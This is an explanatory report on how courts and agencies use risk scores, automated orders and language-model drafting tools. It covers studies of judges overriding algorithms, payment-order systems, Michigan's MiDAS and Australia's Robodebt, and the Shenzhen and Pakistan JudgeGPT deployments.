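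After the recommendation became harsher, officers overrode it only slightly more often, and when they did order a release, supervisors became more likely to reverse them. An officer who treated the recommendation as one consideration among several should have noticed the change and overridden it much more often.

The study does not show how much of this was due to the recommendation itself, because ICE changed the flight-risk scores at the same time and the officers' predictions may have changed too. Hausman acknowledges this limitation, and Albright gives it as the reason her own study isolates the effect better. The officers may also have taken the new settings as a sign of what their superiors wanted.

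Officers influenced the software too. *The Human Factor*, a study of successive versions of the ICE tool, compared how often officers rejected its advice in low-risk and high-risk cases. The wider the gap between the two rates, the more punitive the scoring was in later versions. *The Human Factor* concludes that ICE updated the tool to accommodate its officers' punitive bias. Officers may therefore have agreed with later versions partly because the agency had changed the software to suit them.

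An ICE spokesman told Vice that deportation officers always make the final custody decision. This was formally true before and after the change. HSToday reports that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, ICE released 3 percent of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining. Government inspectors sampled 266 of these releases and found that in 71 percent of them, staff had not sufficiently justified departing from the recommendation. Because the sample included only releases, following a recommendation to detain was safer for officers in at least this respect.

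Before the 2017 change, officers rejected release recommendations well over half the time and almost never rejected detention recommendations. Fear of blame would explain that imbalance, since only a release can lead to a visible mistake. But Hausman also cites criminal judges who showed the opposite pattern, overriding 12 percent of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations.

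### Age, race and sentencing in Virginia

Sentencing judges have more reason than bail judges to depart from a risk score, because they also weigh retribution. In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines to divert low-risk nonviolent offenders from jail or prison and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people whose scores fell just above or just below a cutoff. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. For sex offenders, a score above the cutoff raised the upper end of the recommended sentencing range. Those just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail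 or prison than those just below, and their sentences were 34 percent longer.

Even so, judges in this study overrode 57 percent of recommendations to divert nonviolent offenders and 27 percent of recommendations against diversion, according to Hausman.

Among nonviolent offenders, the scores appear to have shifted jail and prison time from people with low scores to people with high ones, without changing the total. If judges had been misjudging risk, this shift should have reduced crime. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. In the published version of their study, they again report no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

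Youth is among the strongest predictors of crime, so it raises risk scores, but judges traditionally treat it as a reason for leniency because they think young offenders are less to blame. In a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their relative sentence length rose by 53 percent. The actual increases were 4 points and 12 percent.

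A judge who overrides a risk score to keep a 19-year-old out of prison may know that he is likely to reoffend and still think prison is the wrong sentence. A researcher who counted only reoffending would record many such overrides as mistakes. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier studies, including the New York bail simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, overestimated judges' prediction errors for this reason.

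The pattern they found by race is harder to justify. Judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same scores. Statewide, the tool had no detectable effect on racial disparities, though the estimates do not rule out a moderate increase in black defendants' relative sentence length. Disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly at any given score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that marital status and employment also predicted when judges would depart from the recommendation.

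Although the guidelines allowed the sex offender tool only to lengthen sentences, overall incarceration and sentence lengths fell after Virginia introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges a "political shield." In interviews, many judges said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. The researchers call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis," after an offender who featured in political attack ads in the 1980s. It is essentially Albright's blame mechanism, which makes it more credible, but Stevenson and Doleac, like Albright, present it as one possible explanation.

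### Whether overrides improve decisions

If judges have information that the algorithm lacks, their overrides should lead to better results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the sample at 62 judges. As in New York, the law let bail judges there consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct.

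A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one simply because she releases more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores instead. Some of those 80 had stayed in jail, so the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how they would have behaved, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done.

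On average, overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The successful judges had similar politics and experience to the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The successful judges seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm did not have. The less successful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. They also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a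 serious violent crime. In a survey, the less successful judges put far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the successful judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

An override rate is a poor measure of how well a judge reviews recommendations. Two judges could override equally often, with one correcting the algorithm's errors and the other adding new ones.

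These results do not show that judges should always follow an algorithm. In Dane County, Wisconsin, following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than judges' decisions did without it. Overrides may also work better in other settings. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studies parole officers in Georgia, where a risk score determines the recommended level of supervision for each person. Officers followed the recommendation in 6,157 of 8,352 cases near a cutoff. When they chose stricter supervision than recommended, reoffending fell, and when they chose lighter supervision, it did not change significantly. The officers may have spotted risks that the tool missed. But closer supervision might reduce reoffending for almost anyone, in which case the result would be weak evidence of good judgment.

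### The randomized trial

The Dane County data come from what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as the first randomized field trial of a risk assessment's effect on judges. Judges received the PSA's recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of the 1,891 cases. This avoids a weakness of before-and-after studies, in which a new law or a rise in crime may change decisions at the same time as the tool.

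Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the recommendation followed it about 70 percent of the time. These judges' false positive and false negative rates for reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it, and this held across gender and race.

The PSA may have changed individual decisions even though the trial found no clear effect on errors. It might have led a judge to release one defendant she would otherwise have held and to hold another she would otherwise have released, leaving the number of errors the same. The trial suggests that giving these judges the tool neither greatly improved nor greatly harmed their decisions.

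### Agreement and deference

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on automated systems or treat them as "cognitive shortcuts." They point to frequent overrides, the null result in Dane County and the declining influence of Virginia's scores. They think this should ease fears of automation bias, but they call for longer studies and note that the best research covers only a few tools, mostly in the United States. They also cite Viljoen and colleagues' (2019) meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

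The review does not discuss Albright or Hausman, whose studies show recommendations changing many decisions, but its findings are compatible with theirs. In Kentucky, Albright's estimates imply that lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 31 percent to about 46 percent, so the recommendation changed about 15 decisions in every 100. Judges still rejected it in about 54 of every 100 cases. Whether these judges seem easy to influence therefore depends on whether one measures the change in their decisions or only how often they overrode the advice.

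A recommendation can also influence a judge without her relying on it too much. A Kentucky judge who changed her decision may have thought about the case and accepted the legislature's view of how much risk to tolerate, or she may have heard "low risk, release recommended" and stopped listening. The court data do not show which happened, because they do not record what she and the pretrial officer discussed.

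Agreement rates are even less informative, because judges and software often agree even when the software has no influence. In Dane County, judges who did not see the PSA imposed cash bail in 25 percent of cases, and following the PSA alone would have led to cash bail in 36 percent. If these decisions were independent, they would match on cash bail in 9 percent of cases (0.25 × 0.36) and on a signature bond in 48 percent (0.75 × 0.64), for a total agreement rate of 57 percent. The true figure is probably higher, since both rely on the defendant's criminal record. An agreement rate of 70 percent among judges who saw the recommendation could therefore reflect only a small influence.

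Judges may also agree with a score because it supports a decision they have already made. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts. In pretrial hearings, these judges selectively cited risk scores to justify punitive decisions while coping with heavy caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny. In a transcript, such a judge's citation of a high score would look like deference even if the score did not affect the decision.

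To measure a recommendation's influence, researchers need to know what judges would have done without it. They can find out by showing judges the recommendation in randomly chosen cases, as in Dane County, or by comparing cases on either side of a cutoff. Testing for deference also requires cases in which the recommendation is wrong and the judge has enough information to notice.

Accidental errors can sometimes show whether a recommendation influences judges even when it is wrong. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) of calculation errors in the sentencing recommendations given to judges. Recommendations that were too high or too low because of these errors still affected the sentences. Researchers could study risk scores the same way by finding cases in which a wrong date for a missed hearing had raised the score, and checking how often the judge caught the error. Deliberately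 planting errors would put real defendants' liberty at risk, so those experiments would have to use closed files.

Courts could also ask judges to record a provisional decision before they see the recommendation, much as Schlegel sets a preliminary direction before he uses drafting tools. This would show how often judges changed their minds and whether they did so just as readily when the recommendation was wrong. Repeating the exercise over several years would show whether judges checked recommendations less as they became used to the tool.

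## Orders issued without a judge reading the file

A judge can override a risk score, but an automated order takes effect without a judge's involvement. The oldest large-scale example is the payment order, which lets a creditor enforce a claim unless the debtor objects in time. It requires no machine learning or predictions about the debtor.

### The German payment order

The local court in Stuttgart began running Germany's payment-order procedure, the *Mahnverfahren*, on computers on October 1, 1982, and the other states followed over the next years, according to Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg's *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024). Kalamees, Sein and Saare (2025) give the most detailed account of its steps in *Euroopa Liidu liikmesriikide maksekäsumenetluse regulatsiooni ning Euroopa Kohtu praktika analüüs*, a study of payment orders for the Estonian justice ministry.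 Suppose the heating firm from the boiler case uses the procedure to claim €1,800, ignoring the €500 its customer paid in cash.

The firm first fills in an online form. It names the customer, picks the type of claim from a numbered catalogue, states the sum and confirms that it has met its own obligations under the contract. It does not have to justify the claim or attach the invoice. The local court in Hagen has rejected machine-readable applications that came with attachments, because courts have no time to go through them by hand. The claim can be for any amount.

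The software then checks that the application is complete and gives a usable address and a fixed sum of money. For consumer credit, it also checks that the yearly cost of the loan is no more than 12 percentage points above an official base rate, which put the ceiling at 13.27 percent for contracts signed in July 2025. Courts can set limits above which the program refers an amount to a member of staff. If the firm has made an error it can fix, the program sends it a correction request. None of these checks can detect that the boiler failed again within a week.

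If the application passes, the software prints a payment order with the court's seal and no signature. The order carries the name of a *Rechtspfleger*, a court officer who is not a judge but is formally in charge of the case. The officer may step in at any stage but does not normally see the application. The order must include a notice to the customer that the court has not checked whether the firm is entitled to the money.

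She now has two weeks to pay or object. The court encloses an objection form, and she does not have to give a reason. A late objection still counts if the court has not yet issued the next order, according to the European e-Justice Portal. Once she objects, the payment order has no further effect. The case then stops unless either side has asked for a full hearing, in which case it moves to an ordinary court, where the firm must give grounds for its claim for the first time.

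If the customer does nothing, the firm can apply for an enforcement order, and must say whether she has paid anything since the first order. The program checks that no objection has arrived and that the firm has paid the court's fees, then prints the enforcement order. It has the same force as a default judgment, which a court gives against someone who fails to respond to a lawsuit, and the firm can start collecting at once. The customer has two more weeks to challenge it. If she misses that deadline too, she owes the full €1,800.

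The Stuttgart court has handled about 30 million cases this way since 1982 and issued more than 20 million enforcement orders. On average, 42 days pass between the application and the enforcement order. In North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, courts received 1,802,138 payment-order cases in 2025, up 42 percent from 1,272,211 in 2021 (JM NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Mahnsachen vor den Amtsgerichten* (2026)).

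About two in three cases in Stuttgart led to an enforcement order. The published totals do not give an objection rate, but they suggest that debtors objected in at most about a third of cases, and probably far fewer, since the remaining third also includes cases where the debtor paid, the creditor gave up or the letter never arrived.

### The case for automatic payment orders

Most claims in the German system are probably undisputed, partly because creditors sort them before filing. On its service website, Bundesportal, the federal government advises creditors who expect an objection to sue straight away, because a payment order would only be a detour. A judge who read every file would spend most of her time confirming debts nobody denies, and people with real disputes would wait longer for a hearing.

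The procedure is also cheap and fast. By law, the court must process an automated application by the next working day. Stuttgart's scanners can read up to 70 barcoded applications a minute, while typing in a paper form takes about seven minutes. Creditors do not need a lawyer, and Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg considers the procedure particularly suitable for small claims. Someone owed €80 might otherwise never go to court. Debtors who do owe the money also benefit, because they have to pay the creditor's costs, which would be higher in a full lawsuit.

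In practice, few users are individuals with small claims. Of roughly 337,000 applications in the state of Baden-Württemberg in 2023, private citizens filed about 15,000. Businesses filed 195,000, lawyers and debt collectors 112,000, and public authorities 15,000. The creditor usually knows the procedure well, but the debtor may be new to it.

### Estonia's payment orders and the "robot judge"

Estonia has a similar procedure, but for several years many people abroad believed that it had gone further. In March 2019, *Wired* reported that the justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a "robot judge" for small claims. Other outlets repeated the story, including the World Economic Forum in *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019).

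In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the ministry called the *Wired* article misleading and wrote that the Estonian public sector had never had a project to develop an AI judge "or even an ambition" to start one. It was using machine learning only to transcribe hearings and to remove names from published decisions.

The ministry did plan to automate payment orders, which may explain some of the confusion. One department of one courthouse handles all of them. In 2022 its software already generated and sent documents and tracked deadlines, while court officials ran the procedure and checked details such as debtors' addresses. Payment orders make up a large part of the caseload. In 2020 Estonia's county courts received 45,566 of them and 33,658 other civil matters, according to court yearbook figures cited by NJORD Law Firm.

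Estonian courts do not check whether the underlying claim is justified either, although since 2018 the law has excluded some consumer claims with excessive interest or credit costs from the procedure. The ministry has continued to look abroad for models and asked Kalamees and colleagues to report on the automated tools that other countries use. Meanwhile, Estonian law is moving toward closer checks. In November 2023 the Supreme Court held that lenders must prove they lent responsibly even in payment-order cases. Under the ruling, courts must check this even if the borrower does not raise it, which a program that checks only whether a form is complete could not do.

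### Automatic convictions in England and Wales

The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 extends automated orders to criminal law, but only if the defendant actively agrees. Under section 3, an adult or a company accused of certain minor offenses, none of which can carry a prison sentence, can receive an electronic offer of automatic conviction. If the defendant pleads guilty online and agrees to both the conviction and the penalty, that reply produces the conviction without a magistrate considering the case.

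Regulations fix the fine and any penalty points on a driving license in advance. The prosecutor sets the compensation, up to a maximum, and the prosecution costs, for which the section gives no maximum. The defendant then has 28 days to pay.

Someone who ignores the offer is not convicted by this route. The defendant must already have received a notice for the existing "single justice procedure," in which one magistrate decides a case on paper, so the prosecution can continue that way. This avoids the main weakness of payment orders but does not prevent every wrongful conviction. Someone with a valid defense might still plead guilty because it is quick and they have not had legal advice. The Act also treats a reply presented as the defendant's as genuine, so a relative who completed the form could get the defendant convicted.

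A magistrates' court can set aside a conviction that it considers unjust. A single magistrate may do this, but one who is inclined to refuse must pass the case to a larger bench, which lets both sides make their case. The ordinary right of appeal to the Crown Court does not apply, except against a new sentence that magistrates substitute for an unjust penalty. While the law was still a bill, Fair Trials (2022), a campaign group for defendants' rights, objected that cases could go through "without any court involvement."

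Section 3 took effect on November 7, 2023, but it lists no offenses. Nobody can be convicted under it until the government names an offense in regulations that both Houses of Parliament approve.

### Automated court steps in Spain

Spain's Royal Decree-Law 6/2023, in force since early 2024, allows courts to automate individual steps in a case. It defines an automated action as one that a suitably programmed system carries out with no person involved in the particular case. These actions must be simple and require no legal interpretation. Examples include numbering the pages of a file, issuing certificates, and archiving a case once the legal conditions are met.

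The decree allows software to declare a judgment final, meaning that the time for ordinary appeals has run out, which can matter a great deal to the parties. If the system has the wrong delivery date for the judgment, it could make that declaration too early. A draft ruling generated by software, by contrast, does not become a ruling until the competent official approves it. The decree only permits automation, so how much a given court automates depends on the systems that the national or regional authorities install there.

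### When silence counts as agreement

A payment order relies on the debtor to find mistakes. The procedure works only if people who do not owe the money usually object. Some will stay silent, for instance because they assume a document with a court's seal must be right, and the software processes their cases as if they had accepted the debt.

Suppose a court issues *N* orders, a share *w* of them are wrong, and a share *q* of the people who receive wrong orders object. The number of wrong orders that stand is then

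*N* × *w* × (1 − *q*).

The table uses invented numbers. The court issues 100,000 orders, of which 5 percent are wrong. Of the people who do owe the money, 8 percent object, perhaps to gain time.

| People with wrong orders who object | All recipients who object | Wrong orders that stand | Share of standing orders that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.6% | 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 40% | 9.6% | 3,000 | 3.3% |
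| 10% | 8.1% | 4,500 | 4.9% |

The court can observe only the overall objection rate, in the second column. Here that rate falls from 11.6 to 8.1 percent while the number of wrong orders that stand more than quadruples. The same fall could also occur if creditors were filing sounder claims. To tell which has happened, someone would have to check a sample of unchallenged orders against the invoices and payment records.

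EU consumer law limits how far courts may rely on a consumer's silence, whether or not there is a right against solely automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice reasons that consumers may not know their rights, so national courts must look for unfair contract terms on their own initiative. Under certain conditions, they must do so even in payment-order cases. The Court has held that a procedure may violate the right to an effective remedy if its rules on objections create a significant risk that consumers will not object. It has also held that a heavy workload does not excuse a court from checking for unfair terms. The EU's own payment order for cross-border claims requires courts to reject clearly unfounded claims. The German procedure, by contrast, includes no check for unfair terms, and Kalamees and colleagues point out that the court usually receives no documents in which it could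 find them.

### MiDAS: automatic fraud findings in Michigan

The same design did far more damage when a government agency also used software to generate the accusations. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) issued administrative decisions about unemployment benefits, not court judgments, but those decisions also became binding when people did not challenge them.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013. The system compared claimants' reports with wage records from their employers. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but benefits depended on what a person earned each week, so the software could spread a quarter's pay evenly across its 13 weeks. If a worker earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income after that, the software would calculate that she had earned $500 every week, including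 the weeks when she claimed benefits.

When the figures did not match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether she had intentionally given false information. She had ten days to answer. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because their benefits had ended, sometimes years before. If she did not answer, the system could find her guilty of fraud without an employee looking at the case, even though fraud requires intent and the software had no evidence of what she intended. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. After the 30-day appeal period, it could take the money from her wages or tax refunds.

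The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965, or 93 percent, were wrong. Some of these people may have been overpaid by mistake, but they had not committed fraud. A wider review, whose results the agency reported in 2017, found that 85 percent of 40,195 fully automatic findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent of 22,589 findings that involved staff. The cases that reached staff may have been different to begin with, and an error rate of 44 percent is still very high.

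A right to object could not have corrected enough of the system's false accusations. If 80 percent of the 20,965 people wrongly accused in the first review had appealed successfully, which is optimistic, 4,193 wrong findings would still have stood alongside at most 1,462 correct ones. About three-quarters of the remaining findings would have been false. Michigan's system accused claimants before anyone had formed a view about them, whereas a creditor in Germany must at least assert that a particular person owes money, and can expect to lose if the claim is false and the debtor objects.

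In 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Zimmer*, by agreeing to review past findings and not to return to fully automatic ones. Another group of claimants sued the state for damages in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The state argued that they had sued too late, but in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the time limit ran from when the agency took their money, not from when it issued its notices. In 2022 the court ruled that they could seek damages for violations of their right to due process under the state constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, more than seven years after the automatic findings had stopped.

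### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which also made administrative decisions, relied on a similar calculation. From 2016, the government compared the income welfare recipients had reported with annual income data from the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each two-week period, but when the system lacked more detailed records, it divided a person's income evenly over the period covered by the tax data. A student who worked only during the summer could appear to have earned money all year and claimed too much in benefits.

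Robodebt also made it hard to object. A German debtor can stop a payment order by returning a form without giving reasons, but Australians often had to find payslips or bank statements from years earlier to show that their averaged income was wrong. If they could not, or never saw the letter, the calculated debt stood.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It refunded what it had collected and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation to settle a class action. The court approved the settlement in 2021. In 2023 a Royal Commission, the country's highest form of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

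## Rulings drafted by language models

Payment orders follow fixed rules and contain no reasoning about the individual case. A language model can write this kind of reasoning in every case, and a judge can then sign it as her own. Courts in Shenzhen, China, have used such a system since 2023 or 2024 (accounts differ), and more than 1,300 trial judges in Pakistan received a drafting assistant in a randomized study.

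### From the case file to a signed ruling

Suppose a court uses a drafting system for the heating firm's boiler claim, in which the customer says she already paid $500 in cash.

The software first turns the file into text. Text recognition may misread or miss the amount on a photographed handwritten receipt. A long file may also exceed what the model can process at once. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, describe JudgeGPT, the assistant they built for Pakistan's trial courts. It can take in 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, or roughly 250 pages, including the recent conversation. Someone has to split or shorten a longer file, and the finished draft won't show whether a page was left out.

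A language model can summarize the case file and propose the issues for the judge to decide. In a repair dispute, it might list "Was the repair defective?" but leave out "Did the customer pay $500?" A judge who doesn't know the file won't notice that an issue is missing, though she can easily spot one that is badly worded.

JudgeGPT also gives the model relevant law through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the judge's request before the model answers. Its library holds 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes, split into slightly overlapping passages of about 1,000 tokens. The system picks search terms from the request, ranks the passages by how well their words match, and adds the top ten. The model answers from these roughly 20 pages of law and whatever it learned in training.

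The search can miss the right rule in several ways. Because the ranking relies on keywords, a search for "defective repair" may miss a ruling about "faulty workmanship." One passage may state a general rule while the exception is in another that ranked eleventh. The opinions run from 1900 to 2024, so a newer precedent will be missing unless someone adds it. The model can still write a confident answer in each case.

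The software in *JUSTICE* (2026), a research system for writing Chinese judgments, decides who wins. It retrieves statutes and a similar past case, forms a preliminary conclusion, and then writes the judgment. Its designers say this sequence imitates how human judges work. A court could instead have the judge state the outcome and use the model only to write the reasons.

It is easier to test how well a model writes the reasons for a ruling than how well it handles the whole process. *ChJGBench* (2026) gives models the background and findings of fact from a Chinese judgment and has them write the reasoning and the ruling. A model could do well on this test and still mishandle a raw case file, because the court has already settled disputed facts, such as whether $500 changed hands.

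Models can also make legal errors. Sprick's *AI for China's Courts* reports results from LawBench, a test of Chinese legal AI. The models did remarkably well at predicting criminal sentences and calculating damages, but much worse at citing specific articles of law or applying them accurately. Newer models may do better.

JudgeGPT's footnotes link to the retrieved passages, so a judge can open the source. The model also has hidden instructions to cite only cases it has received. This should make invented cases less common, but a working link proves only that the passage exists. The passage might summarize the losing side's argument or state a rule that the court goes on to reject.

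Finally, the judge edits the draft. She can quickly fix errors that are visible on the page, such as a wrong name or a clumsy sentence. But she has to go back to the file to discover that the draft leaves out the customer's receipt, and that takes much of the time the system was supposed to save.

### Shenzhen's drafting system

Shenzhen's courts have 1,173 judges and handle more than 700,000 cases a year, according to China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. Their AI system is used in case filing, document review, hearings and drafting. It analyzes the facts and disputed issues, finds precedents and generates reasoning for the judgment. During a hearing, it can analyze statements as people make them and help the judge spot inconsistencies.

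Preparing a document now reportedly takes less than five minutes instead of an hour. The courts had used the system in 95 percent of civil, commercial and administrative cases by the time of the report, but it is unclear from this figure how many of those rulings contained reasons written by the model. One senior judge, Fu Luqi, told Xinhua that the system had found discrepancies in a set of loan agreements. This led her to investigate further, and she resolved a longstanding dispute in a single hearing.

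*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes the Shenzhen system as arguably the first case of a court systematically using a language model to write opinions. Liu and Li found that the work follows a fixed order in which the judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons into the final judgment. Schlegel's method is similar.

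Liu and Li argue that this pattern is typical and will persist however much the technology improves, because judges are ultimately accountable for the result. According to Sprick, China's Supreme People's Court declared in 2022 that AI should never replace a judge in making a decision, "regardless of technological advances."

Accountability gives a judge a reason to keep control of the outcome mainly when someone is likely to find a mistake. In a routine case that nobody will appeal, she risks little by letting the model propose the result. The technology already allows this, since systems such as *JUSTICE* form the preliminary conclusion themselves. Sprick also suggests that judges may take comfort in having AI "share responsibility" for hard decisions, which would weaken the incentive that Liu and Li rely on.

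Liu and Li suggest that even keeping the same order of work may amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what the judge already believes. Suppose the boiler judge leans toward the firm after a quick look at the file. If she writes the reasons herself, she has to explain why she disbelieves the customer, and she may find that she can't. A model asked to justify a ruling for the firm will produce a plausible explanation in seconds, and it would have done the same for the customer. Liu and Li tested this in an experiment with real judges, but the evidence was mixed.

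Whoever trains the model can also influence the reasons given in a ruling. China's Supreme People's Court introduced its own legal language model, Faxin, in November 2024. Sprick reports that Faxin is marketed as having a "correct political orientation." A judge might decide a case independently and then sign reasons that reflect the priorities of the model's developers.

### The claim of 50 percent more cases

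The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court announced that the city's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024. Zheng (2026) reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that the AI system now covers 85 judicial procedures and that courts in dozens more Chinese cities will adopt it.

This is the court's own figure for a system it built, and it does not show that the system caused the increase. The court may have received more cases, reorganized its staff or settled more disputes early. A better test would compare Shenzhen with similar courts that did not have the system, before and after Shenzhen introduced it.

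The starting point is also unclear. A rise of 249 cases per judge, to 744, implies an average of 495 in 2024, but China Daily had earlier reported an average of nearly 600 a year. Measured from 600, the increase would be 24 percent instead of 50. The two sources may count cases differently.

China Daily reported that in the system's first months, from July to September, the number of civil and commercial cases that the courts resolved rose by 31 percent, while the monthly average per judge rose by 48.5 percent, from 33 to 49. Both figures can be true only if fewer judges were sharing the work or if the two use different baselines.

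A judge who finishes 744 cases a year averages about three every working day. Some are probably simple, but this pace leaves little time to check each draft against its file.

### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

The strongest evidence comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Mehmood and colleagues worked with the country's Federal Judicial Academy to enroll 1,559 trial judges, about half of the national total, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group received JudgeGPT and targeted training in how to use it. Another received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology. The control group took only the general course.

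The targeted training consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, plus assignments. Judges practiced legal research, summarizing and drafting, and learned to check the output against its sources.

| | JudgeGPT and targeted training | JudgeGPT and general course | General course only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges assigned | 1,197 | 180 | 182 |
| Additional logins per judge, compared with control | 56 | 10 | – |
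| Additional prompts per judge, compared with control | 212 | 25 | – |
| Use generative AI at least once or twice a week | about 68% | about 61% | 55% |
| Change in support for AI on a 4-point scale | +0.23 | +0.23 | – |

The totals for logins and prompts exaggerate the effect of training because some judges with targeted training got their accounts in March 2024, while those who took the general course got theirs in February 2025. A fairer comparison uses the same length of time for both groups. By week 40 of access, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each and those with the general course fewer than 50, which fits the researchers' claim of a fourfold increase.

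Giving judges access to the tool without targeted training made them more favorable toward AI, by about as much as giving them both. It did not clearly increase the share of frequent users, since the difference between 61 and 55 percent could be due to chance. The trial cannot show whether access alone helped judges resolve more cases, because the available court statistics end in 2024, before this group got the tool.

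More than half of the control judges, who had no JudgeGPT accounts, said they used generative AI at least once or twice a week, presumably ChatGPT or something similar. The trial may therefore understate the difference between using AI and not using it at all.

Use of JudgeGPT later fell. In March 2025, 692 people used it, about half of those registered. By May 2026 only 234 did, or 15 percent, and the remaining users averaged 14 prompts a month, down from 38. Some judges may have switched to newer commercial tools, and others may have found they didn't need one. Either way, these judges did not become dependent on JudgeGPT itself.

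### More cases resolved

Pakistan publishes case counts by district, not by judge, so the researchers calculated the share of each district's judges who had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024. They then compared changes in the number of resolved cases across districts, controlling for permanent differences between districts and for yearly changes that affected all of them.

Training every judge in a district, compared with training none, would add an estimated 9,239 resolved cases a year. In the median district, about 20 percent of judges had received the training, so the expected gain is 0.20 × 9,239, or about 1,848 cases. This is 6.3 percent of the average district's 29,201 cases.

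The estimate held up when the researchers left out one region at a time, and it was far larger than the effects they found when they randomly shuffled the treatment. Districts with many trained judges did not differ significantly beforehand from those with few.

However, the effect seems too large for the amount of use. The researchers calculate that it implies each trained judge resolved about 38 more cases a month, a third more than the usual 115. From March to August 2024, when only the first group had accounts, the platform recorded 82,720 prompts, or about 27 per account each month. On average, a trained judge would thus have resolved more extra cases than she sent prompts. It is hard to believe that the tool alone did so much, even though one good answer can help with several cases. The course itself may also have made judges more efficient.

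Other changes may have contributed. Judges volunteered for the trial, so a district's share of trained judges depended partly on how many had signed up, and districts with many volunteers might have been improving for other reasons. Cases closed nationwide also rose by half in 2024, from 3.3 million to almost 5 million, and the researchers had only that one year of data after the training. The evidence that the program increased output is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase.

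The researchers also estimate that eight judges with JudgeGPT could handle the caseload of ten without it, at a cost of about $6.50 a month per active user. They call this a modeled benchmark because they did not observe any court reducing its staff. The estimate depends on the same large effect per judge.

### Appeals, writing scores and correctness

A court could resolve more cases by deciding them carelessly, so the researchers checked the appeal rate, which averaged about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases. At median exposure, the estimated rate fell by less than 0.2 per 1,000, a decline that is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections for testing several outcomes. These appeals went to other judges within the trial courts. Data on reversals by higher courts may not be available for several more years.

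A stable appeal rate is weak evidence that the decisions were correct. Losing parties appeal if they can afford to and think they might win, and many people with good grounds do not appeal. Suppose people appeal 2 percent of correct decisions and 5 percent of wrong ones. A tool that caused ten more wrong decisions in every 1,000 would then add only 0.3 appeals, too few for this study to detect reliably. A fluent draft might also discourage appeals by making a bad decision look well reasoned.

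The researchers also examined about 4,000 opinions that participating judges had submitted through the courses. An AI-text detector classified 15 percent of the control group's text as AI-generated. The estimated share was 8.5 percentage points higher for judges who used JudgeGPT after targeted training and 28 points higher for those who used it after the general course. These estimates come from only 191 judges and are imprecise. A joint test could not rule out that JudgeGPT had no effect on the share in either group.

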